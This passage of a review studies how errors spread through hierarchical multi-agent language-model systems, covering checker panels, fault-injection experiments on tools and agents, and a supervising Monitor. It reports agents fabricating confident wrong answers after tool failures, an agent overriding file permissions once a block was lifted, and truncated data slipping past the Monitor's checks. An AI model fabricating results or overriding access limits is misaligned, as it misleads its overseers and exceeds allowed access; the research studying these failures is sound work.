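|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% | 10% | 41% |
| One | 2.7% | 13% | 5.8% | 26% |
| Two | 0.7% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 24% |
| Three | 0.2% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 27% |

When there is a blind spot, adding a third checker raises the error rate in accepted work, because it rejects another 20% of the good work while nearly all the remaining errors are ones no checker can detect. This assumes that blind-spot errors always pass. If the checkers reject them by accident as often as they reject good work, extra checkers keep lowering the error rate, but never below 3.2%.

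Requiring a majority instead of unanimity doesn't remove the problem. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges already believe. Assuming an unlimited supply of attempts, it lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

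For example, suppose a third of wrong answers fool each judge 90% of the time and the rest never do, while each judge accepts each correct answer 95% of the time. A single judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones, while a large panel accepts 33% of wrong answers and nearly 100% of correct ones. The panel's answers are less reliable than the single judge's because acceptance of wrong answers rises by a relative 11%, and acceptance of correct answers by only 5%. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for harm on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

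Repeating a check reduces error in some settings. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority of N independent checks of the same answer is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). This bound follows from standard probability theory when each check is right at least two times in three, and it puts the error below 1% after 83 checks. But the theorem applies only if the checks are independent and are right more often than chance by a known margin. For a learned judge, someone has to establish that margin separately, and the paper warns that "repeated agreement does not supply that justification".

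### Hierarchies of approval

Economists studied chains of fallible approvers long before such chains were built from language models. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In what they call a *polyarchy*, any unit can approve a project alone, and a project that one unit rejects can go to another.

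*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives the simplest version of the model. If one evaluator accepts a project with probability q, a two-level hierarchy accepts it with probability q² and a two-unit polyarchy with probability q(2 − q). Suppose each evaluator accepts 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, like the controller above. The hierarchy then accepts 64% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones, so its second level keeps out bad projects but also rejects many good ones. The polyarchy accepts 96% of the good projects and 36% of the bad ones.

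Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much bad projects lose and good ones earn. The two structures reach different decisions only when the evaluators disagree, so the hierarchy is better if the projects they disagree about lose money on average. With the numbers above, the evaluators are as likely to disagree about a good project as about a bad one. If 90% of projects are good, the hierarchy is better only when a bad project loses more than nine times what a good one earns.

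In the economists' model, a rejected project can't be reconsidered, while a controller that rejects good work can ask for it again. Adding a second independent checker raises the expected number of attempts from 1.35 to 1.72, which may matter little if the task is a web search. The model fits better when the work can't be repeated, for example because the budget has run out. It also fits hierarchies with little communication, because its evaluators tell each other only whether they judged a project good or bad.

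Sah and Stiglitz also combine the two structures. A polyarchy of two units, each a two-level hierarchy, accepts 87% of good projects and 8% of bad ones, which beats a single evaluator on both counts. They show that with enough layers of this kind, even very fallible evaluators can screen perfectly, provided their judgments are better than random. Cost prevents this in practice. Sah (1991) makes the same point about a classic engineering theorem on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, which requires an infinite number of components.

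But for language models, perfect screening faces another obstacle besides cost, because it also requires evaluators whose errors are independent. If every evaluator approves the same 30% of bad projects, no arrangement of evaluators will keep those projects out.

### The error-amplification theorem

Banu uses a similar model to compare teams with and without a central checker. In the theorem, n agents work on separate subtasks, and each errs with probability p. The team fails if at least one error survives in the final output. The *amplification factor* is the team's failure probability divided by p, the probability that one agent fails on one subtask.

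- Without a check, the factor is at most n.
- With a central hub that detects each error with probability d, it is at most n(1 − d).

The proof starts with the chance that at least one of n agents errs, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. Dividing by p gives at most n. In the team with a hub, an error survives only if it occurs and escapes detection, so p(1 − d) replaces p in the numerator.

In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change, and each has a probability p = 0.1 of making an error. Without a reviewer, the change fails 27.1% of the time, which is 2.71 times the error rate of a single agent. With a reviewer that catches half the errors, it fails 14.3% of the time, or 1.43 times that rate.

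These bounds generously assume that errors are independent across subtasks and that the hub detects them at roughly the same rate everywhere. They also assume no false alarms and no retries, so a detected error disappears as if a perfect worker had repaired it at once. For five subtasks with p = 0.1 and d = 0.8, this model gives a failure rate of 9.6%, while discard-and-retry gives 12.8% because some of the replacement work is wrong too.

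The largest assumption is the detection rate, d. Banu argues that the hub can detect errors because it sees all the outputs and the original division of the task, and so can compare the outputs. But the subtasks are separate, so a missing month of rain doesn't contradict anything in the temperature data, and comparing the two reports won't expose it. The theorem shows how much a given detection rate helps, but not whether a controller has a meaningful one. Banu does not infer n or d from published amplification factors (17.2 for unchecked teams and 4.4 for centralised ones), because those are averages over different tasks and designs.

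### REPA: measuring how agents pass errors on

The models above treat an error as either caught or missed. An agent can also soften an error, pass on part of it or turn it into a different one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to measure how each agent changes the errors it receives, and then predict the effect on the whole system. They call their method Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

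The method runs each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance. The method then uses many such pairs to fit two matrices for each agent. The first describes how the inserted error and the changes in other agents' messages combine to change the agent's input. The second describes how a change in the agent's input changes its output.

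REPA predicts a new case by taking the measured size of the inserted error and multiplying it by the share that each step in the workflow passes on. Suppose the error changes a worker's input by 0.8, and the worker passes on half of that, so its report changes by 0.4. If three quarters of that change reaches the controller's input, and the controller passes on half of it, the final answer changes by 0.15. When an error can reach the answer by several routes, REPA adds up their contributions. Because it uses matrices, it can also represent a factual error that turns into an irrelevant answer later in the workflow.

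Yu and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models and six workflows on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. One workflow was hierarchical; the others included debate and parallel voting. REPA predicted which test conditions would change the final answer most, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. The average correlation was 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted error without modelling the agents in between.

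This is a large difference, but some of it may have little to do with modelling the agents. The regression used a single fit for errors given to every agent and errors given to only one, while REPA used information about where each error entered. A separate regression for each placement would have been a fairer comparison. REPA was also only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. The model that scored the changes received a description of the inserted error, with an instruction not to use it as evidence.

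These prediction results combine all six workflows, so they don't show how well REPA works for a hierarchy in particular. When the same factual error went to every agent that read the shared input, the largest model lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy in every workflow, including the hierarchical one. Averaged over the six workflows, the three models lost 16 to 27 points, compared with about 2 to 4 when only one agent received the error. Putting an error into more places would do more damage anyway, but the pattern is also what a shared blind spot would produce, because a controller that has read the same false document as its workers has no reason to doubt them.

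Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions from ten sources. Three are existing sets of multi-document questions, and the rest cover subjects such as DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 across the sources but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The accuracy of its size predictions varied even more. Their average error was 0.02 on DNA but 0.39 on photosynthesis, despite a rank correlation of 0.82 there. Each source has only 30 test questions, so some of this variation may be noise.

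REPA can also trace a problem back to the agent that caused it. Yu and colleagues tested this by disabling the first agent in the workflow, so that it returned only a placeholder saying that no answer was available. REPA identified the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% when the agent was chosen from local changes alone. However, a placeholder is an easy failure to notice, and the method compares the faulty run with a healthy run of the same question. A controller in ordinary use has no healthy run, and if it had one, it could use that run's answer.

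## Experiments that break a tool beneath an agent

The smallest hierarchy, one agent above one tool, is the easiest to test because the experimenter controls what the tool returns. If the agent sees the tool's whole output and still misses a fault, its report to a controller above it will probably contain no sign of the fault.

In an early test, Sun, Min and colleagues (*Tools Fail*, 2024) gave five models arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's answer that they had corrupted by changing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. Many would have done better without the calculator. They caught errors more often in problems they could solve unaided. A short warning that the tool can be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. Those models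 are now old, and arithmetic is an unusually easy case because a model can check a sum by redoing it, but can't do the same for a database lookup.

### Loud and quiet faults in the same tasks

Kraishan tested agents on longer jobs, using 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In this benchmark, agents operate simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel-booking site, over several rounds of user requests. Software between the agent and its tools injected one of four faults. Three were loud (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter). The fourth was quiet. The call succeeded but returned a number off by 20% to 60%, a list with one item missing (like the rainfall table without October), or a field with the wrong content.

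The study consisted of 1,920 trials on six models, including trials without a fault. Kraishan excluded 226 trials that were meant to have a fault because the agent never made the call that would have triggered it.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Environment ended in the expected state | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
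| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults overall. The three kinds of loud fault had almost identical detection rates, even though they require quite different responses. The rate for wrong values was over 30 points lower. When the faults occurred doesn't explain this gap, because timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step.

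The 58.8% may overstate how often agents noticed wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call had succeeded (first row). If they would have flagged the same share of the corrupted results for unrelated reasons, they caught only about 44% of the remaining wrong values ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)). The same correction gives 88% for the loud faults. This correction may be too large, since a successful call can return bad news, such as an almost empty fuel tank, and an agent that comments on it isn't raising a false alarm.

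However, no agent could have caught all of the wrong values. Kraishan mentions a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity and a list that was longer a moment earlier, both of which an attentive reader could spot. But an agent can't tell that a stock price is 20% too high if it has never seen the real one. The 41% of wrong values that agents missed include both kinds, so the figure is a better measure of how often such faults get through than of how careless the agents were.

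### How the study decided what counted as noticing

A language model coded each trial from one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, without being shown whether there had been a fault. Kraishan obtained the 26.8% by having the model code a call from the middle of each fault-free run.

The first version of the coding had three categories: the agent didn't react, it acknowledged a problem, or it noticed something odd and explained it away. Kraishan coded 100 trials by hand without seeing the model's labels, and agreement on the three categories was poor (kappa 0.47). Most of the disagreements were cases that Kraishan labeled as acknowledging a problem and the model labeled as explaining it away. The study therefore reports only whether the agent treated the result as a problem. On the 92 trials that both coded, they agreed 86% of the time on this simpler question (kappa 0.69).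 That level of agreement is adequate for interpreting a gap of 32 points, but less so for differences of five or ten.

The simpler question also doesn't distinguish an agent that notices an anomaly and dismisses it from one that never notices. A controller would want to know the difference, since it might see the dismissed anomaly in the agent's report and take it more seriously than the agent did.

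### Why a wrong value can leave the end state intact

According to the table, wrong values hardly affected the final state of the environment. Kraishan compared each faulted run with a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. The models' behaviour varies from run to run, so even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The 60.4% for runs with wrong values is close to that. Only a missing tool clearly lowered this rate.

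This comparison can't detect an error in what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads eleven rainfall files and reports 840 mm leaves the files in the same state as one that reports 905 mm. If the agent's job is to return information to a controller, the environment can end up in the right state while the controller gets the wrong answer.

The same limitation may explain a result that seems to disagree with Kraishan's. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on tasks such as booking a meeting or a flight. Agents passed 97.5% of the time when the only injected fault was a truncated response and 93.75% when it was a rate limit, so truncated data did less harm than an explicit refusal to serve the request. But the tests check only whether the booking or order ends up in the right state, and an agent can often book a meeting correctly after reading a truncated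 calendar. The tasks were also easy, with scheduling taking about two tool calls on average.

In Kraishan's trials, agents that noticed a fault had about 1.5 times the odds of recovering as agents that missed a fault of the same type, though the association weakens after allowing for differences between models. Across all fault types, agents reached the expected state 55.6% of the time when they had noticed the fault and 55.7% when they hadn't, but this comparison is misleading because wrong values are both the hardest faults to notice and among the least harmful to the end state.

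### Recovery when a retry would be enough

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates loud faults from quiet ones and temporary faults from permanent ones. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and many of the tasks have more than one valid route to the goal. The quiet faults include physically impossible values, internal contradictions, irrelevant answers and missing fields. A run counts as a recovery if the agent gets past the fault by retrying or taking another route, or stops when the task has become impossible.

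Across nine models, which had all received a warning that tools might fail, the recovery rates were:

| | Loud fault | Quiet fault |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

ToolMaze measures detection only indirectly, most closely in the first row. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so calling the same tool again gets past it. Agents usually got past the fault when they saw an error message and usually didn't when the message was missing, which suggests that most of the 54-point gap comes from agents not noticing the fault. The second row is harder to interpret because agents often failed to work around a permanent fault even when the tool returned an error message.

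ToolMaze's quiet faults, such as a negative stock count, should also be easier to catch than a missing October.

### What agents say after a tool fails

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* looks at the agent's final answer, which is what a controller would receive. The study uses 30 tasks that involve real files, databases, shell commands and a local web server. Each task has a known correct answer and another way of reaching it if the first tool fails. Nine kinds of fault strike the first call that matches a chosen target. Temporary faults clear on half of the retries, and persistent ones never do. (None of the nine forges a message that the task has succeeded, as some browser tests do.)

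A judge model classified the final answer of each of 2,100 faulted runs as correct, as a *fabrication*, which asserts a wrong or unsupported value, or as an honest failure, which includes saying that the data was unavailable and giving no result. Two other models graded a sample and agreed on 94% of the runs (kappa 0.91). When they labelled the agent's behaviour, such as a retry loop or drift from the goal, their kappa was only 0.58. The coarser question produced the more reliable label, as in Kraishan's study, and here the judge also had a correct answer to compare with.

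Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in 19% of runs and fabricated an answer in 26%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly in 33% and fabricated an answer in 19%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 were correct much more often, in 63% and 68% of runs, but Haiku fabricated an answer in 19% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. A controller choosing a worker by its success rate would see little difference between Haiku and DeepSeek, although Haiku's failures are far more likely to be confident wrong answers.

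The kind of fault mattered too:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one example, a tool returned half the rows in a sales table. The agent made the same error as in the rainfall example, adding up those rows and reporting a total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the correct total was $48,750.

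The 38.3% probably understates the danger of truncated data, because it counts all 307 runs in which the fault fired, including 84 where it changed nothing, such as when the result had only one row. The claim that the kind of fault matters more than the model has weaker support. The kind of fault explains about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variation comes from neither.

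The success rate for denied permissions was low partly because the test's rules stopped agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that block, DeepSeek's success rate on those faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Not every operator would want an agent to recover this way, because it overrides an access restriction.

### Silent ingestion

The study attributes fabrication to *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on that data. An alternative explanation would be that agents fabricate after repeated retries have used up their steps and filled their context with errors.

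With persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that retried at least three times fabricated in 7.0% and usually reported failure honestly. This gap partly reflects the mix of faults. A truncated result doesn't visibly fail, so those runs all fall in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. For denied permissions and missing logins alone, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The retry counts do show that agents rarely question degraded data. When the fault returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

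A second experiment provides better evidence by changing only the payload, the content that the tool returns. It used 27 tasks and kept the tool and the failure's timing and persistence the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned a misleading part of the data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit statement that the data was unavailable.

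Nothing else differed, so the content must have caused the gap. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a denial. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a denial, so silent ingestion explains little about that model, which apparently fabricates whether or not the tool returns any data.

In a hierarchy, a worker's tools should therefore return an error when they can't return everything. A file reader that returns an error when October's data is missing is safer than one that returns the other eleven months.

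### The Monitor's four checks

The same study adds a supervisor called the Monitor, which makes the system a little more like a hierarchy with a controller. The Monitor uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents use. After an error appears in the trace, the Monitor reviews each further step and can send the agent advice up to five times per run, such as to stop retrying a call that will never succeed.

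It also checks the final answer in up to four stages:

- **S1, grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, the Monitor vetoes the answer.
- **S2, surfacing.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- **S3, recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it again from the rows the agent retrieved, and a mismatch leads to a veto. This stage runs before an S1 veto takes effect, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
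- **S4, drift.** A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question the user asked. It doesn't judge whether the numbers are right.

A vetoed answer goes back to the agent with instructions, and the agent may revise it once. An agent whose correct answer is vetoed can therefore defend it.

An early version of the Monitor asked a model directly whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model couldn't verify most answers, so it judged how plausible they looked, and a sum over truncated data looks as plausible as a correct sum. Correct answers also outnumbered fabrications by 2.6 to 1 in the runs without a Monitor. If the mix was similar here, the early Monitor was about three times as likely to veto a given wrong answer as a given correct one, even though its vetoes were split almost evenly between the two.

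The final version raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without S4, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The two Llama models each gained over 20 points in correct answers, but some of that gain may come from a stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the final check. Haiku fabricated less, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. S3 sometimes rejected a correct result because it misread what the task required, such as a total converted to another currency.

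### Why truncated data gets past the Monitor

On truncated data, the Monitor only reduced fabrications from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without S4, the rate was 40.7%, no better than having no Monitor at all. Applying the checks to some hypothetical rainfall runs shows the problem:

| What happened | Answer | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got twelve months and added them correctly | 905 mm | S3 gets 905 and accepts |
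| The agent got twelve months and added them wrongly | 915 mm | S3 gets 905 and vetoes |
| The agent got no data and made up a figure | 900 mm | S1 finds no source and vetoes |
| The agent got eleven months and added them correctly | 840 mm | S3 gets 840 and accepts |

In the last row, the answer agrees with everything the agent received. S1 to S3 don't catch the error because they compare the answer with the tool outputs, and here the tool output is wrong. S4 doesn't catch it either, because 840 mm is an answer to the right question. If the agent had guessed the missing figure and happened to get the correct total, 905 mm, S3 would have vetoed it.

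The step-by-step supervision doesn't help with truncated data because it responds only to errors, and truncation doesn't produce one. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never acted.

So the Monitor is an outside check on the agent's reasoning but not on its data. To check the data, it would need the expected number of months, as the verifier in Babu and Agrawal's self-healing system does.

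### Rules learned from sound results

Panthi and Abdelfattah check the data that tools return. Their software infers rules from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive, that a status comes from a short list, or that one field always equals a fixed multiple of another. When a later result breaks a rule, the software attaches a note, which the agent can ignore, that describes the problem and lists the tools the agent could use instead.

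On 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with quiet faults, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four DeepSeek and Qwen models. In an audit, the rules flagged about 80% of the faulty results and only 1.4% of the sound ones. Agents can therefore still fail about 72% of the time even when an outside check catches most faults.

The useful part of the note was the list of tools. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list and kept the warning, completion fell to the same level as with no note, and restoring the list added 11 points. A general warning with the list worked about as well as an exact description of the fault, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. These agents seem to have needed more help deciding what to do next than understanding what was wrong.

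The rules are much weaker against faults their designers didn't have in mind. Panthi and Abdelfattah took faults from a published catalogue of incidents in a live system, and the person who wrote the test cases didn't know what kinds of rule the software could learn. Detection fell to about 46%. In one breakdown, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text.

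The learned rules would catch the missing October if the tool returns one record with a field for each month, because the absent field breaks a rule. If the tool returns a list of monthly rows, a list of eleven would pass because none of the rules checks the number of rows.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also compared their notes with a second language model that reviews each tool call before it runs. The reviewer improved completion by about 4 points, which could be chance, and increased the cost sixfold. The notes improved completion by 15 points and increased the cost by 7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewer, which is mainly meant to catch bad calls rather than bad results.

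### Does deliberation help?

The two main studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps agents handle tool failures. Kraishan compared three *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but did not clearly differ in how often they recovered. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* instead tested the same agents with instructions to act without writing out their reasoning first. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on truncated data.

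Kraishan compares some deliberation with more, while the other study compares some with none. Kraishan's ordinary models were told to work step by step and could still write about a result before acting on it. Both results could be right if writing a sentence or two about a result is enough for an agent to catch the faults it can catch, and further thought goes mostly into planning.

They also measured different outcomes. Removing the written reasoning barely changed the rate of correct answers, which was 45.5% instead of 45.6%. The extra fabrications replaced honest failures, which fell from 37% to 29%. So reasoning didn't help these agents complete more tasks, but made them more likely to admit when they failed. Kraishan also found no gain in completed work, but did not measure fabrication.

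The drop in noticing may be partly due to how it was measured, since Kraishan judges noticing from what the agent writes. A reasoning model that notices the anomaly in its private reasoning and changes course without mentioning it would be counted as noticing less and acting more, which is the reported pattern. The difference was clear only for Qwen. For Claude it depended on the statistical model, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

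Three other results suggest that extra deliberation helps little. Panthi and Abdelfattah gave two DeepSeek models up to 8,192 tokens of thinking on the ToolMaze tasks. Without the notes, the models completed 27 of 160 tasks both with and without thinking. In Gupta's tests, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that reflection helps. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject a calculator's answer, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79% to 70%. Models reasoning this way sometimes miscopied the equation and then rejected a correct answer.

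### Does a warning help?

A warning is easy to add, but it helped little in the two main studies. Kraishan added a line that told two Claude variants to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 60.6% of the wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it. In the other study, an instruction to report missing data and never invent a value cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, mostly where the tool had returned an error. It didn't reduce fabrication on truncated data (38% without it, 40% with it), because an agent has to detect a gap before it can report it.

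Zhu and colleagues found a much larger effect. For temporary quiet faults, a warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's task success from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. The warning had little effect on some weaker models, such as MiniMax-M2.7, which went from 9.5% to 9.25%. Even the models with large gains stayed well below the roughly 70% they achieved without faults.

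Several things could explain why this warning worked and Kraishan's didn't. This one told the agent what to look for, including missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong types. It also pointed out that other tools might do the same job and that stopping with an explanation was acceptable, so some of the gain may come from better responses rather than better detection. ToolMaze's quiet faults are also often absurd, which makes them easier for a forewarned agent to notice. Finally, the models were stronger than Kraishan's and better able to use the advice.

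### Which models these results describe

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small or older models. Kraishan tested Haiku 4.5, two DeepSeek models and two versions of Qwen3. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Haiku 4.5, and used the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 only as the judge. ToolMaze tested the strongest set, including GPT-5.5 and the Gemini and Claude models above. Stronger models now exist, but none of the six studies tests them as agents.

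In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 17.9-point gain in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery. The trend is rough because it rests on six models from several developers, and size is a poor guide to how capable a newer model will be. The response to the warning suggests that the strongest models may do better than this trend implies, at least when someone tells them what to look for.

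A stronger model might well count eleven rows and remember that a year has twelve months. It would have a harder time noticing that a list of last year's customer orders was truncated, because it couldn't tell from general knowledge how many orders there should be.

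## Experiments that put faults into whole hierarchies

Testing a controller above other agents is harder than testing an agent above a tool, because a fault can enter at more places and the controller may never see where it entered. Two published studies use "hierarchical" and "flat" to mean different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In one, hierarchical teams lost less performance than any other kind when one member began to make mistakes. In the other, a hierarchical team completed about 3% of its tasks after a fault in its messages, while a flat team completed 53%.

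### Corrupting one worker

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, took six published multi-agent systems, ran them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and corrupted one agent at a time. They sorted the systems into three structures:

- In a *linear* team, work moves one way down a chain. MetaGPT, for example, imitates a software company with roles such as product manager, engineer and tester.
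- In a *flat* team, the agents talk back and forth. Camel has a "User" agent that gives instructions and an "Assistant" that carries them out.
- In a *hierarchical* team, several agents work on the same problem and a higher-level agent reads their answers. In MAD, two debaters argue and a judge gives the final answer.

The researchers corrupted agents in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions so that it still does its job but slips in errors its teammates are unlikely to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and puts errors into its outgoing messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences of each message. AutoInject lets the experimenter control the number and type of errors.

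The teams wrote code, answered trick arithmetic questions, translated sentences and compared chatbot answers. On average, the hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points out of 100, the flat teams 10.5 and the linear teams 23.7. The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, perhaps as a share of the fault-free score. The comparison may favor the hierarchical teams, because both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, while one linear and one flat system only wrote code, the task on which scores fell most.

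Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which always sees several versions of the same answer. That makes its job much easier than most controllers' jobs. If one debater reports 840 mm of rainfall and the other reports 905 mm, the judge knows that at least one is wrong. A controller that has divided the work into separate parts gets only one rainfall total and has no other figure to compare it with.

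### Planted errors and natural ones

Syntax errors did less damage than errors in code that ran but did the wrong thing. Three of the six systems did better when AutoInject altered 60% of the lines in a message instead of 40%, because the errors became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections.

The teams also gave too much weight to what an agent wrote about its own work. In one example, a reviewing agent spotted a bug in a short program but approved the same program when a comment said the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

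They then added an Inspector, an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors, and told the other agents to challenge what they received. In a linear coding team called Self-collaboration, a corrupted coder had cut the score from 76.2% to 43.3%. The Inspector alone raised it to 74.4%. The two measures together raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96% of the loss.

But the Inspector barely helped when nobody had planted any errors. The score rose only from 76.2% to 76.4%, so the Inspector repaired almost none of the roughly 24% of problems that the team got wrong by itself. The planted errors were ones that the underlying model could recognise. The natural errors were mostly ones that it couldn't, or at least couldn't fix, which is what a shared blind spot would look like. A single Camel run shows the same pattern within one program. The User agent noticed a planted error and asked for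 a correction, but overlooked an older error nearby. (The rewrite happened to fix both.)

The 5.5-point loss is hard to apply to ordinary use because it measures how well the teams coped with errors that somebody else had inserted.

### When the fault is in the instructions

In their main tests, Huang and colleagues corrupted an agent that did the work, such as a coder or a debater. In two systems, they also corrupted the agents that hand out work and measured how many programming problems the teams still solved.

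| System | Faulty instructor | Faulty worker |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 25.3% (User) | 29.3% (Assistant) |
| MetaGPT | 22.0% (product manager) | 26.8% (engineer) |

A faulty instructor did more harm in both systems. A plausible explanation is that Camel's Assistant is meant to follow instructions and seldom recognises a bad one. However, the differences were seven or eight problems out of 164, which could easily be chance. The study classifies neither system as hierarchical, and it never corrupted a judge or any other agent at the top of a hierarchy.

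Checking the worker's results wouldn't expose a faulty instruction, because a worker sent to the wrong folder can still add up every file in it correctly.

### What an amplification factor of 17.2 measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five designs on six benchmarks without planting any faults. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All designs had the same prompts, tools and computing budget. One design was a single agent. In the *independent* design, several agents work alone and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. In the *decentralised* design, agents debate with each other, and in the *centralised* design, they work under an orchestrator. The *hybrid* design has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between workers.

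The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator limits the factor to 4.4. These factors can't be ratios of a team's error rate to a single agent's. The single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would fail only about 1.9 times as often.

The current version of the paper defines two factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which use the tokens in each run's record to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Only the task-level factor resembles the quantity in Banu's amplification theorem.

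| Design | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column is calculated from the average success rates in the second, and its values are slightly lower than the paper's range. On these averages, adding workers and an orchestrator barely changed the failure rate. The trace-level factor also did not significantly predict success in a statistical model that included the other measures of coordination (p = 0.66). This is weak evidence against the factor, because each design has a single value of it for all benchmarks, and five values are too few to separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the designs.

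### Checking or coordination?

Even if the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is real, it can't all come from checking. The orchestrator divides the task, sends out instructions over several rounds, compares the answers and writes the final result, none of which happens in the independent team. An experiment on checking alone would keep the division of work and the number of rounds the same, and remove only the orchestrator's ability to question or reject a result. The decentralised team, which has no orchestrator, solved slightly more tasks than the centralised one.

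The best evidence on checking comes from a breakdown by type of error:

| Type of error | Single agent | Under an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out something established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 9.1% |
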